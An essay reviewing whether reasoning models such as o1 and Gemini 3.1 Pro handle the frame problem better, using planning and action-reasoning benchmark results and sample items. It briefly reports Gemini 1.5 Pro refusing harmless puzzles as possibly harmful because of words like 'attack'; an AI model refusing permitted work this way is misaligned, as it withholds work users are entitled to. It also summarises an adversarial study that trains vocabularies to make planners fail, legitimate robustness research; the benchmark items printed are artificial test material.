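# Did reasoning models change the evidence on the frame problem?

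## The frame problem and three explanations of a better score

The frame problem is the difficulty of working out what an action changes, and which facts matter to a task, without considering everything else. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as a puzzle about writing down the effects of actions in logic. Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how any thinker, human or machine, keeps to what matters. Researchers could now test both versions on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write text by predicting one fragment after another. By 2023 they answered everyday questions fluently but still failed some very simple tests of planning and of tracking a changing situation, and several researchers connected those failures with the frame problem.

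In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. About a week later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that an early version of o1 solved 52.8% of a set of planning problems with disguised names, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. The three had long argued that language models work by "approximate retrieval" of material from their training. They wrote that o1 instead seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". If the earlier failures were evidence that language models cannot cope with the frame problem, the new successes might be evidence that they can. That depends on which frame problem one means and on how o1 got its higher score.

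### What an action leaves alone

The original puzzle, here called the technical frame problem, is how to represent what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. Painting an object a colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there.

Suppose a red object A is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. In classical logic, the rules for painting and moving establish that A is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that the move changed A's colour.

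The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, and painting an object does not change its position. Most actions leave most properties alone, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost MN such axioms. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000 of them.

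Logicians wanted to replace all of these with one default, the common sense law of inertia, which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is hard to formalise in classical logic because the law has an open-ended list of exceptions, and a new premise can never remove an old conclusion. For example, moving an object does change its colour if it lands in a pot of paint. So researchers developed "non-monotonic" logics, which allow a system to withdraw conclusions, but these had problems too. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the best-known case, the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive, someone loads a gun, time passes, and someone fires the gun at Fred. By default, living things stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded, but here the two defaults cannot both hold. The rules of a naive system don't favour the reading in which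 Fred dies over the one in which the gun becomes unloaded without cause during the wait.

Logicians found ways round this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved" for logic-based AI. Planning programs have the solution built in. They read tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes each action by its preconditions and the properties it makes true or false. The programs assume that the action leaves every other property unchanged.

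A language model has no such convention to rely on when it reads the same task in English. The planning test *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives the model a paragraph on stacking blocks that covers what each move requires and what it changes. The paragraph leaves out that the other blocks stay put, so the model has to supply the law of inertia itself. In this limited sense, such tests bear on the technical frame problem, which logicians settled decades ago.

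### What matters when anything might

The philosophers' version, here called the relevance problem, is how a thinker considers only what matters when anything might matter. The usual illustration is a robot that makes tea. It stores what it knows as a long list of sentences about things like the cup's location, the room's temperature, the teapot's colour and the date. When it takes the cup out of the cupboard, it must update the list. The cup's location has changed and the room's temperature has not, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with fifty facts can check them all every time it moves its arm, but one that knows as much as a person cannot.

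Most symbolic AI programs update only the entries for things an action obviously affected and leave the rest alone, a strategy the AI researcher Drew McDermott named "sleeping dog". It takes little computation and is usually right, but it fails in the case of the spoon, which the robot never checks because its goal didn't involve a spoon.

For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, this leaves the main question unanswered, because the robot still can't know that it has revised everything that needed revising. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't obviously help, because what is relevant depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that someone can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is now bare. Fodor also argued that no one can specify in advance what will be relevant,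 since anything could turn out to bear on the consequences of an action, just as anything could turn out to bear on a scientific theory. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and an early critic of AI, added that rules for each context only postpone the problem. The robot must first recognise which context it is in, and it can do so only from features it has already picked out as relevant. Picking out those features requires a wider context, and so on. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

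Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the problem with a story about robots that must rescue a battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery. It knows that the bomb is on the same wagon, but fails to infer that the bomb will come out too. The second robot deduces the side effects of its plan one by one, and has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. The third robot is designed to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off. Its classifications may all have been correct, but it failed because it had to consider each implication in order to dismiss it. Dennett concludes that a creature that can solve any problem, but only if given a million years,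 is not intelligent.

Not everyone accepted that this is one problem, or a well-posed one. Lormand records protests from McDermott and Hayes that the philosophers' worries have no connection with the original puzzle. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) raise an objection that is more useful for judging machines, pointing out that people never weigh all the relevant evidence either. Someone thinking in an ordinary, reasonable way might plan a dinner for Granny, remember that she likes Italian food, settle on osso bucco, and forget that she once complained about the quality of veal. On their account, information is more relevant the more it affects one's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process, and a sensible mind follows the easiest path as long as the effects are worth the effort.

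Fodor objected that proposals of this kind still need a cut-off, and that its placement is what needs explaining. He may well be right as a matter of theory, but people fail his standard too, so using it as a test can hardly show what machines lack. A fairer test is whether a model gets a good result with modest effort, which an experimenter can measure.

### From standard models to reasoning models

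A standard language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, learns to predict text and is then trained further on human ratings of its answers. It can work through a problem in steps if asked, but it hasn't been trained specifically to make those steps solve the problem. A reasoning model has had that training. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to write a long chain of thought before answering, to notice its mistakes and to change approach when stuck. It learned this through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and is rewarded for success. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, compares o1 to a specialised extension of the old trick of telling a model to "think step by step".

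This chain is made up of reasoning tokens, and their number is the closest available measure of the model's effort. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the time it spent thinking. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1 solved 93% when OpenAI sampled 1,000 attempts at each problem and chose among them with a learned scoring function. The extra 19 percentage points came from generating candidates and choosing among them, which is not what people usually mean by a sense of relevance. Outsiders could not easily tell how much of this also happened within a single chain of thought, because OpenAI hid the raw text. Valmeekam and colleagues could only guess at the mechanism when they tested o1.

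### Why the earlier failures seemed to matter

The tests of language models that bear most directly on the frame problem require a model to work out what is true after a series of actions. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) is one such test. It describes the frame problem as the difficulty of accounting for the fluents (properties that can change, such as where a block is) that an action does not affect, and it adds questions about ramifications, an action's indirect effects. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) examines the wrong answers that GPT-4o and other standard models gave to questions of this type. Sometimes the models changed the state of objects unrelated to the action. This error breaks the law of inertia, which says that whatever an action does not affect stays the same, and it is about as close to the technical frame problem as a language model's mistake can come.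 *ProRAC* puts the reverse error in the same category, where an object fails to change although the action was performed on it. That looks more like a missed effect, which a system that applied the law of inertia perfectly could also produce.

The link to the relevance problem is looser and involves recall. Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench because most claims about planning by language models rested on common-sense tasks, where nobody can tell whether a model is planning or retrieving what it has read. A model asked to plan a trip abroad may mention the passport because thousands of travel guides do. If it can no longer plan once the familiar words are gone, it probably never worked out what mattered. Dennett had proposed much the same check for people and robots. We attribute intelligence to someone making a midnight snack because we assume they would have acted differently if the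 turkey had been poisoned or the knife had been too fragile to spread mayonnaise.

Still, a wrong plan can have simpler causes, such as a slip in a long stretch of bookkeeping, so the failures were only suggestive. The models' ordinary successes can also be read the opposite way. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn from, and that this lets them focus on what is relevant. Direct tests of this idea are few and small. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked 13 models which of ten facts about a city matter for a walk to the library. Several commercial models scored consistently well, but the test covered only one scenario and used the paper's own marking scheme.

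### Three explanations and their predictions

At least three things could explain why a reasoning model does better than its predecessors on such tests. One is relevance handling, in which the model reasons only about what bears on the task, without having to work through the rest. Another is search, in which the model generates and checks many candidate steps or solutions until one works. A third is recall, in which the model recognises material from its training, perhaps because that training included more puzzles of the same type.

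These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the test. The predictions below follow from the definitions, not from the experiments, and are used to interpret the experimental results. "Effort" means the number of reasoning tokens.

| Change to the test | Relevance handling | Search | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful names removed | Score and effort hold | Score and effort hold | Score collapses |
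| Irrelevant facts added | Score and effort hold | Score holds for a while, effort climbs | Score drops if the additions hide or mimic a familiar pattern |
| Unfamiliar domain | Score holds if the description is complete | Score holds if the model can check its steps | Score drops |
| Token budget runs out | Small loss | Heavy loss on larger problems | Small loss |

Removing names mainly tests for recall. Names make no difference to a pure search program. Fast Downward, a conventional planner that Valmeekam and colleagues ran for comparison, averaged 0.265 seconds per problem with both the plain names and the disguised ones. So a score that survives renaming cannot by itself distinguish search from relevance handling. If the score holds but the model needs many more tokens, the familiar names had probably reduced the work it needed to do, and it now makes up for their absence by searching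 more. A drop in the score is also weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Sperber and Wilson observe that seeing a snake brings one's beliefs about snakes to mind, which is a large part of how people find what is relevant. Random strings would remove that help for a person too.

Adding irrelevant facts separates search from relevance handling better than anything else in the table, at least when the facts add options and not just words. A blind search through ten-step plans with four possible moves at each step has to consider 4<sup>10</sup> sequences, about a million. Distractors that double the number of moves raise this to 8<sup>10</sup>, about a billion. Real search prunes, so it grows much more slowly, but it still grows unless the pruning removes the distractors before the model examines them. Pruning that does this is a form of relevance handling. Dennett's list-making robot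 shows that a system can be perfect at identifying what to ignore while its effort still rises with every item it ignores.

It is hard to tell whether a domain is unfamiliar to a model, because outsiders rarely see the training data and a puzzle with new names and scenery may have an old structure. Search also needs a way to check its candidates. The rules of a blocks puzzle determine whether a move is legal, but a dinner for Granny has no comparable check. Nearly all the tests in question resemble the blocks puzzle, and the model gets the relevant facts in advance, which Dreyfus would have said leaves out the hard part.

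Results under token limits need the most careful interpretation. A search that runs out of tokens has not reached the answer yet, so its score should depend heavily on the budget, while a model that goes straight to what matters should lose little. But a forty-step plan takes many tokens to write out however well a model understands the problem, so token use should be compared with the number of steps the solution requires. Even then, the limit may come from outside the model. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that o1-preview's token use levelled off on longer problems and suspected a cap, which may have held its score down.

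More than one of the three explanations can be true at once. A model might recall that block puzzles become easy once every block is on the table, use this to discard most of the possible moves, and then search through the few that remain. Training makes the explanations even harder to tell apart, because a model that found a tactic by long search while being rewarded for correct answers may simply recall it when tested.

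## Planning tests with the meaningful names removed

To test for recall, an experimenter can consistently replace the names of actions and properties in a PDDL planning task with unrelated words or random strings. The rules keep their structure, so the renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner. Valmeekam and colleagues included renamed versions in PlanBench for this purpose.

### One problem in three vocabularies

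Most renaming studies use Blocksworld, in which one hand moves blocks between a table and stacks. Suppose blocks A and C are on the table, block B is on C, and the goal is to have C on B. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview, the early version of o1, the same problem with a fourth, unused block on the table.

The hand has four possible actions. A block counts as clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

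| Plain name | Disguised name | What must be true first | What becomes true | What becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | Attack X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds X | All three preconditions |
| Put down X | Succumb X | The hand holds X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | The precondition |
| Unstack X from Y | Feast X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, Y is clear | All three preconditions |
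| Stack X on Y | Overcome X from Y | The hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | Both preconditions |

The plan takes four steps. B is on top of C, so the hand first unstacks B. That makes C clear but leaves the hand full. Putting B on the table empties the hand and makes B clear again. The hand can now pick up C, which only requires that C be clear and on the table and that the hand be empty. The last step is to stack C on B, which is possible because the hand is holding C and B is clear. Block A stays on the table throughout. It doesn't appear in any of the steps, and the solver has to assume that it hasn't moved.

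The disguised names in the table come from Mystery Blocksworld, the version of the test that uses misleading words. It also renames the properties: "clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "on" becomes "craves". The same problem now starts with object B craving object C, and the goal is for C to crave B. The solution is to feast B from C, succumb B, attack C and overcome C from B. The words don't help, and some mislead, but the solution follows from the rules as before. Overcoming C from B requires pain C, which attacking C supplies. Attacking C requires province C, which feasting B from C supplies. In the version with random strings, attacking is "u64y1a9apusmslxb" and province is "tv30k33pzoulq16w".

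In these puzzles, three blocks and a hand allow only 22 arrangements, and five blocks allow 866, so a program could try them all almost instantly. The prompt also lists every object, property and action in the puzzle, and in the example above, the only thing to ignore is block A. The tea-making robot had a harder job, because nobody had told it that a spoon in the cup might matter. Renaming can therefore show how much a model depends on the meanings of words, but not whether it would pick out the right facts in a situation that nobody had described for it.

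### PlanBench before and after o1

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 and an open model called BLOOM on Blocksworld problems. About 3% of the models' plans worked, and human volunteers did substantially better. Standard models then improved steadily on the plain version. GPT-4 solved about a third of PlanBench's 600 tasks, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps, and in 2024 Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 62.6%.

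There was no such progress on Mystery Blocksworld. The best result by a standard model was GPT-4's 26 out of 600, or 4.3%, with one worked example in the prompt. Without an example, most models solved none. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer on the grounds that a reply could be harmful, presumably because the problems use words like "attack" and "pain".

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether these models failed because they couldn't decode the words. They gave GPT-4 a prompt that explained what the words meant, for example that "province" means that a block is clear. GPT-4 could solve a third of the plain tasks, and language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions. It should therefore have solved close to a third of the translated tasks, but it solved 10%. The unfamiliar words were evidently only part of the difficulty, and GPT-4 seems to have been unable to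 combine translating with planning even when it could do a fair amount of each.

The o1 models did much better, though unevenly:

| Test | Number of tasks | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plain names | 600 | 56.6% | 97.8% |
| Blocksworld, misleading words | 600 | 19.1% | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld, random strings | 600 | 3.5% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, plain names, 20 to 40 steps | 110 | 0.9% | 23.6% |
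| Logistics (moving packages by truck and plane), plain names | 200 | not tested | 94% |
| Logistics, random strings | 200 | not tested | 52% |

o1-preview solved 46% fewer Blocksworld tasks when the meaningful names were replaced with misleading words, and 62% fewer when they were replaced with random strings. A search program would have lost nothing. A model that relied entirely on familiar words would have failed almost completely with the random strings, which Valmeekam and colleagues had generated afresh so that no model could have met them in training. Neither explanation fits the results neatly on its own. The random-string prompts also used a different format, which may account for some of the larger drop, but o1-preview still clearly relied heavily on the meanings of the words.

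The result on longer tasks shows a different kind of weakness, because those tasks kept their ordinary names. They have 6 to 20 blocks, and o1-preview mostly solved the ones that needed fewer than 28 steps. Blind search quickly becomes impractical at this size, since ten blocks already allow about 105 million arrangements. A solver can avoid the search by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which never takes more than four actions per block. A model that knew this method would only need to keep track of which step came next.

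One of o1-preview's failed plans shows how it could lose track of where the blocks were. The six blocks stood in a single tower with A at the bottom, then C, E, F, B and D. The model took D off and put it down, took B off, and then placed B on C, which still had E and F on top. The goal did include B on C, but that move was not yet possible.

An outside program can easily catch errors like this one. When Valmeekam and colleagues had a checker report the first illegal step and ask for a new plan, o1-preview solved 98.2% of the 110 long tasks within seven rounds. On Sokoban, a harder puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, the same procedure raised its score from 12.7% to 43.6%. o1-preview therefore seems to generate good candidate plans but check them unreliably, which is closer to search than to the other two explanations. These results don't settle the matter, because a model that relied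 on recall could also use corrections.

### Goals that no plan can reach

A good planner should also notice when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues took 100 of the small plain tasks and made each goal impossible by adding a condition. In one task, D had to be on C while C was on D. This was one of only 27 tasks that o1-preview correctly said had no solution. For 19 others it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54 it gave a full plan that could not work. Earlier models had generally identified none of the impossible tasks.

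When random strings replaced the names, o1-preview identified 16% of the impossible tasks. It also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible, which it never did with plain names.

These results fit poorly with both of the more favorable explanations. The four blocks in the example allow only 125 arrangements, and a full search would have shown that none met the goal. A model good at finding what mattered wouldn't have needed to search, because the two conditions contradict each other. o1-preview apparently did neither reliably. It may have learned during training that problems have answers, in which case producing a plausible plan would usually have succeeded, but OpenAI has not said what problems it used for training.

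### Larger tasks and newer models

PlanBench's 600 tasks are small, old and public. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since extended it to models from 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, where planning programs compete, and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in total. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

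Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools, so it couldn't write a planning program and run it. VAL, a standard validation program, checked every plan. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced all the names of actions, properties and objects with random strings. They also ran three conventional planners, each with 30 minutes per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 competition.

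| System | Solved with plain names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | none |

The results for GPT-4.1, a standard model, fit the recall explanation. It solved a few of the tasks with meaningful names and none without them. The reasoning models kept between 59% and 94% of their scores when the names were removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best conventional planner with meaningful names, and came within three tasks of it with random strings. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from its training on problems that require reasoning. That is plausible,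 although the two models also differ in other ways.

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 plain tasks in Spanner, which is about collecting spanners and tightening nuts with them, and 44 in Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies. Scorpion Maidu solved 30 and 23. In Rovers, where several planetary vehicles divide the work of collecting samples and sending back data, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. The models did best in domains with repetitive plans. A routine that feeds four children also feeds two hundred, so once a model has found it, it mostly has to repeat it carefully. This may also be how GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for Miconic, an elevator domain, since it could hardly have found the plan by trying sequences of moves.

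So a high score here may come from a good routine rather than extensive search. A model could work out that routine from the rules or remember it from training.

### Did Gemini recognise the puzzles?

The random strings hide the names but not the structure. A grid where an agent can push objects but not pull them looks like Sokoban whatever the objects are called. Google lets users see the reasoning of its Gemini models, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the puzzle in four of the eight domains and never in the other four.

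| Domain | Recognised in disguise | Plain names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 |

This is the renaming studies' most direct test of the recall explanation. If Gemini owed its score on disguised tasks to recognising old puzzles, it should have done much worse in the domains it failed to recognise. It lost only seven tasks out of 141 in those four domains (four, one, one and one). It also lost seven overall, out of 104, in the four domains it did recognise, so recognition gave it no visible advantage.

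The differences within individual domains are too small to interpret, because each model had only one attempt per task and the scores are noisy. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with plain names, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner tasks. But the overall result doesn't depend on a task or two in any one domain, because a model that relied on recognizing the names would have solved dozens fewer tasks with random strings.

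A more serious objection is that a model can use something it remembers without naming it. The tasks were new but used existing domains. Miconic dates from about 2000, and many plans and solution methods have been published for domains like it. Gemini might have followed a familiar routine for elevators without writing that the strings described an elevator. Still, to apply such a routine to random strings, it would have had to match the routine to the rules in the prompt, which is more than retrieving a stored answer. Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised tasks, so removing the names evidently made the tasks harder for it, even where its score did not drop much.

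The other models look different. DeepSeek-R1 lost the most in the four domains that Gemini recognised, where it fell from 50 tasks to 12, compared with a fall from 107 to 81 in the others. GPT-5 shows a milder version of the same pattern, falling from 73 to 43 in the first group and from 132 to 109 in the second. Blocksworld and Sokoban are among the best-known puzzles in AI, so their names may have helped these models recall a lot of useful material that they couldn't recall without them. These puzzles may also be harder to solve symbolically, since an early move in Sokoban can make a later one impossible. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro may not hold for reasoning models in general.

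### PlanBench in 2026

Some newer models now do well on the original PlanBench tasks, but one result from 2026 looks like a step backwards. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model translates a task into PDDL and a conventional planner solves it. An updated version of the study compares this system with the same models working alone. Each score is an average over three runs of 50 problems.

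| PlanBench test | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Logistics, disguised | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.4 trailed Gemini 3 Flash, a model built for speed, by more than 45 points on every test, which is odd. Noisy marking cannot explain the gap. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer, and its verdicts on the same GPT-5.4 plans varied by up to ten points on these tests. The disguised names aren't the main reason either, because GPT-5.4 did worse on Depots, which has plain names, than on Mystery Blocksworld, which has disguised ones. GPT-5.4 also didn't misunderstand the tasks. When it only had to write them out in PDDL and leave the planning to a planner, the combined system solved every problem in three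 of the four tests.

GPT-5-mini, working alone, averaged 76.6% on the same four tests, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%. GPT-5.4 probably did little or no reasoning before it answered. OpenAI lets users set how much its recent models reason, and GPT-5.4's scores resemble those of standard models, which answer immediately. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of results, and rerunning the tests at several reasoning settings would settle it. If it is right, GPT-5.4 could describe what each action changes but couldn't find a plan without working through the steps.

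Gemini 3 Flash's near-perfect scores are weaker evidence against recall than they seem, because Mystery Blocksworld and its vocabulary have been public for years. A recent model may have seen many discussions of what "province" and "harmony" stand for. Corrêa and colleagues provide better evidence by using new tasks and random strings.

Standard models can also do better on disguised tasks than their early record suggests. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, a standard model, solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. That 40% is far above standard models' earlier scores on Mystery Blocksworld, which were all below 5%.

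The tasks were easier, which probably explains much of the difference. In the pool they came from, the typical solution took four actions and none took more than ten. The prompt also told the model to reason through the changes of state, and meaningless tokens may be less distracting than misleading words. With only 40 tasks, the margins of error are wide. Still, the result is a reminder that the finding that standard models fail without meaningful names came from particular tasks and prompts.

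### Names chosen to mislead

These tests replace meaningful names with random strings or misleading words. o1-preview did worse with random strings than with misleading words. But in *EvoPlan* (2026), a planning system built on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B had the most trouble with misleading English words, which also made the model's reasoning longer.

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent new vocabularies for simple planning tasks, rewarding it whenever a reasoning model then failed to produce a working plan. They gave extra reward for words far in meaning from the originals. They used a conventional solver to confirm that every renamed task still had a solution.

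| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Names trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Fetching a key and unlocking a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Fetching a key and unlocking a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |

The door task shows how much the choice of words can hurt planning. DeepSeek-R1 did fairly well with random words, so it could plan without the usual names, but it failed six times out of seven when the names were bad enough. The attack model had been trained on the failures of a different DeepSeek model, yet its vocabularies also worked against o4-mini, which comes from another company. Both targets date from 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so well with random strings, was not part of the experiment, and whether the newest models would also fail with such names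 remains an open question.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the misleading names stood for. In a task about walking to a particular object, it recovered most of the meanings, including in the vocabularies it had failed to plan with. When the researchers rewrote the task using its translations, the model usually found a working plan. The results for Blocksworld and o4-mini were broadly similar, although the models had more trouble decoding the Blocksworld names.

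GPT-4 had failed at Mystery Blocksworld even when given the dictionary. DeepSeek-R1 could write its own dictionary and use it to plan well, but often didn't unless told to. This may be because decoding and planning in a single answer is harder than doing them one after the other. But it also resembles the mistake of Dennett's first robot, which knew that the bomb was on the wagon but did not use that knowledge when it mattered.

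## Questions about what an action changes and leaves unchanged

In a planning test, a model must find actions that lead to a goal. A more direct test of the technical frame problem gives the model the actions, and the model must work out what is true afterwards. The starting state and the rules determine the answer, so the model has no plans to compare. It only has to apply each action and keep everything else the same. If reasoning models also do better on these questions, searching through candidate plans can't explain the improvement.

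### One move and its consequences

Handa and colleagues built ActionReasoningBench from existing planning domains and added new properties to the domains' rules. In their version of Blocksworld, a block is stable if it is clear and on the table, and it can be painted if it is stable and the hand is empty. So "stable" depends on "clear", which depends on "on". The descriptions of the four actions never mention stability or paint.

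One question starts with two towers of blocks. The first is b4, b1, b7, b5 and b3, from bottom to top, and the second is b6 with b2 on it. The hand takes b3 off b5 and puts it on the table, and the model has to list everything that is now true.

| After the move | Kind of fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| b3 is on the table | Direct effect | The rule for putting a block down says so |
| b2 is on b6 | Unchanged | Nothing in the rules links it to the move |
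| b5 is clear | Ramification | Nothing is on b5 any more |
| b3 is stable | Ramification | b3 is clear and on the table |
| b6 is not stable | Unchanged | b2 still covers it |

Ramifications complicate the law of inertia. If the hand had taken b2 off b6 instead, b6 would have become stable although nobody moved it. While the hand held b2, no block could have been painted. A solver that preserved every property of every untouched block would get both cases wrong. A correct solver has to apply inertia to the basic facts, such as which block is on which, and then recompute the facts that depend on them.

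GPT-4o got the move right and correctly identified b5 as now clear. But it listed b4 and b6 as clear, stable and ready to paint, although the same answer placed b1 on b4 and b2 on b6. It also listed b2 as not clear, although according to the question nothing was on it, and the move did not affect that. GPT-4o applied the new rule for stability correctly, and its mistakes were about facts that had not changed.

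### Seven correct answers

ActionReasoningBench covers eight domains and sequences of 1 to 19 actions. Handa and colleagues used a planner to generate the sequences and a logic program to compute the resulting states. They tested models on 3,498 questions with sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions. Some questions are true/false, and others require a free-form answer, usually a list.

Some questions concern facts that no action can change, such as which locations are connected. On the true/false versions, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 80% with one action to 67.5% with 19, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73% to 61%. GPT-4o fell only from 85% to 83%. Handa and colleagues suggest that models overlook these facts because they don't appear among the effects of any action. That would be a very pure case of the frame problem, but the evidence is weak. The standard errors are between 6 and 9 points, so even the Llama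 models' drops could be noise. A copy of the 8B model trained on the benchmark's own questions improved from 89% to 97% as the number of actions increased.

The effect was much larger on the ramification questions. Under the original rules, GPT-4o gave correct free answers to 88% of questions about one object's properties after a single action, and to 73% of questions about the whole state. With the added constraints, it got none right for action sequences of any length. Handa and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the usual effects of actions in these public domains, since its answers often left out the new properties. That would support the recall explanation, but the answer about the two towers doesn't fit it well. There, GPT-4o used the new properties and made its mistake on "clear", one of the original properties.

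o1-preview scored 18.4% on the same kind of question. The number of questions behind that figure follows from the published standard errors. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error s is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so n = p(1 − p)/s². For sequences of one action, that gives 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.1249², or about 12.

| Actions in the sequence | o1-preview's score | Standard error | Implied number of questions | Implied correct answers |
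|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.00% | 12.49 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 23.07% | 11.68 | 13 | 3 |
| 19 | 7.69% | 7.38 | 13 | 1 |

The total is 7 correct answers out of 38, or 18.4%. Because there were so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 33%. The difference from GPT-4o is probably real. If GPT-4o answered the same 38 questions, two equally good models would produce a split at least as lopsided as seven to nothing only about 1% of the time. But the apparent decline at 19 actions depends on only two answers, and the 18.4% is too imprecise to compare with scores on other tests.

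The answer key may also be wrong in places. Wu and Liu found labelling errors in ActionReasoningBench when they used it for their own study. In one case, the key counted a sequence of actions as possible even though its second step has a hoist put down a crate it isn't holding. A few errors like that would matter in a set of 38.

The true/false questions about ramifications show a smaller gap. The same calculation gives these counts:

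| Actions in the sequence | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 21 (81%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| 10 | 12 of 21 (57%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| 19 | 12 of 21 (57%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

o1-preview has no results for two groups of questions with long prompts. On the groups that both models answered, it got 39 of 49 right and GPT-4o got 34. Guessing would get about half, and a difference of five could easily be chance.

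One of o1-preview's wrong free answers shows why the 18.4% is hard to interpret. In the question, block b9 was "removed from" b8, which under the rules meant that the hand was now holding b9. o1-preview instead put b9 on the table and left the hand empty. Given that mistake, it correctly inferred that b9 was stable and could be painted. It also called b1 and b7 clear, although b8 was still on b1 and b1 was still on b7. The whole answer counted as a failure because it got a direct effect and some unchanged facts wrong, even though its reasoning about ramifications was sound.

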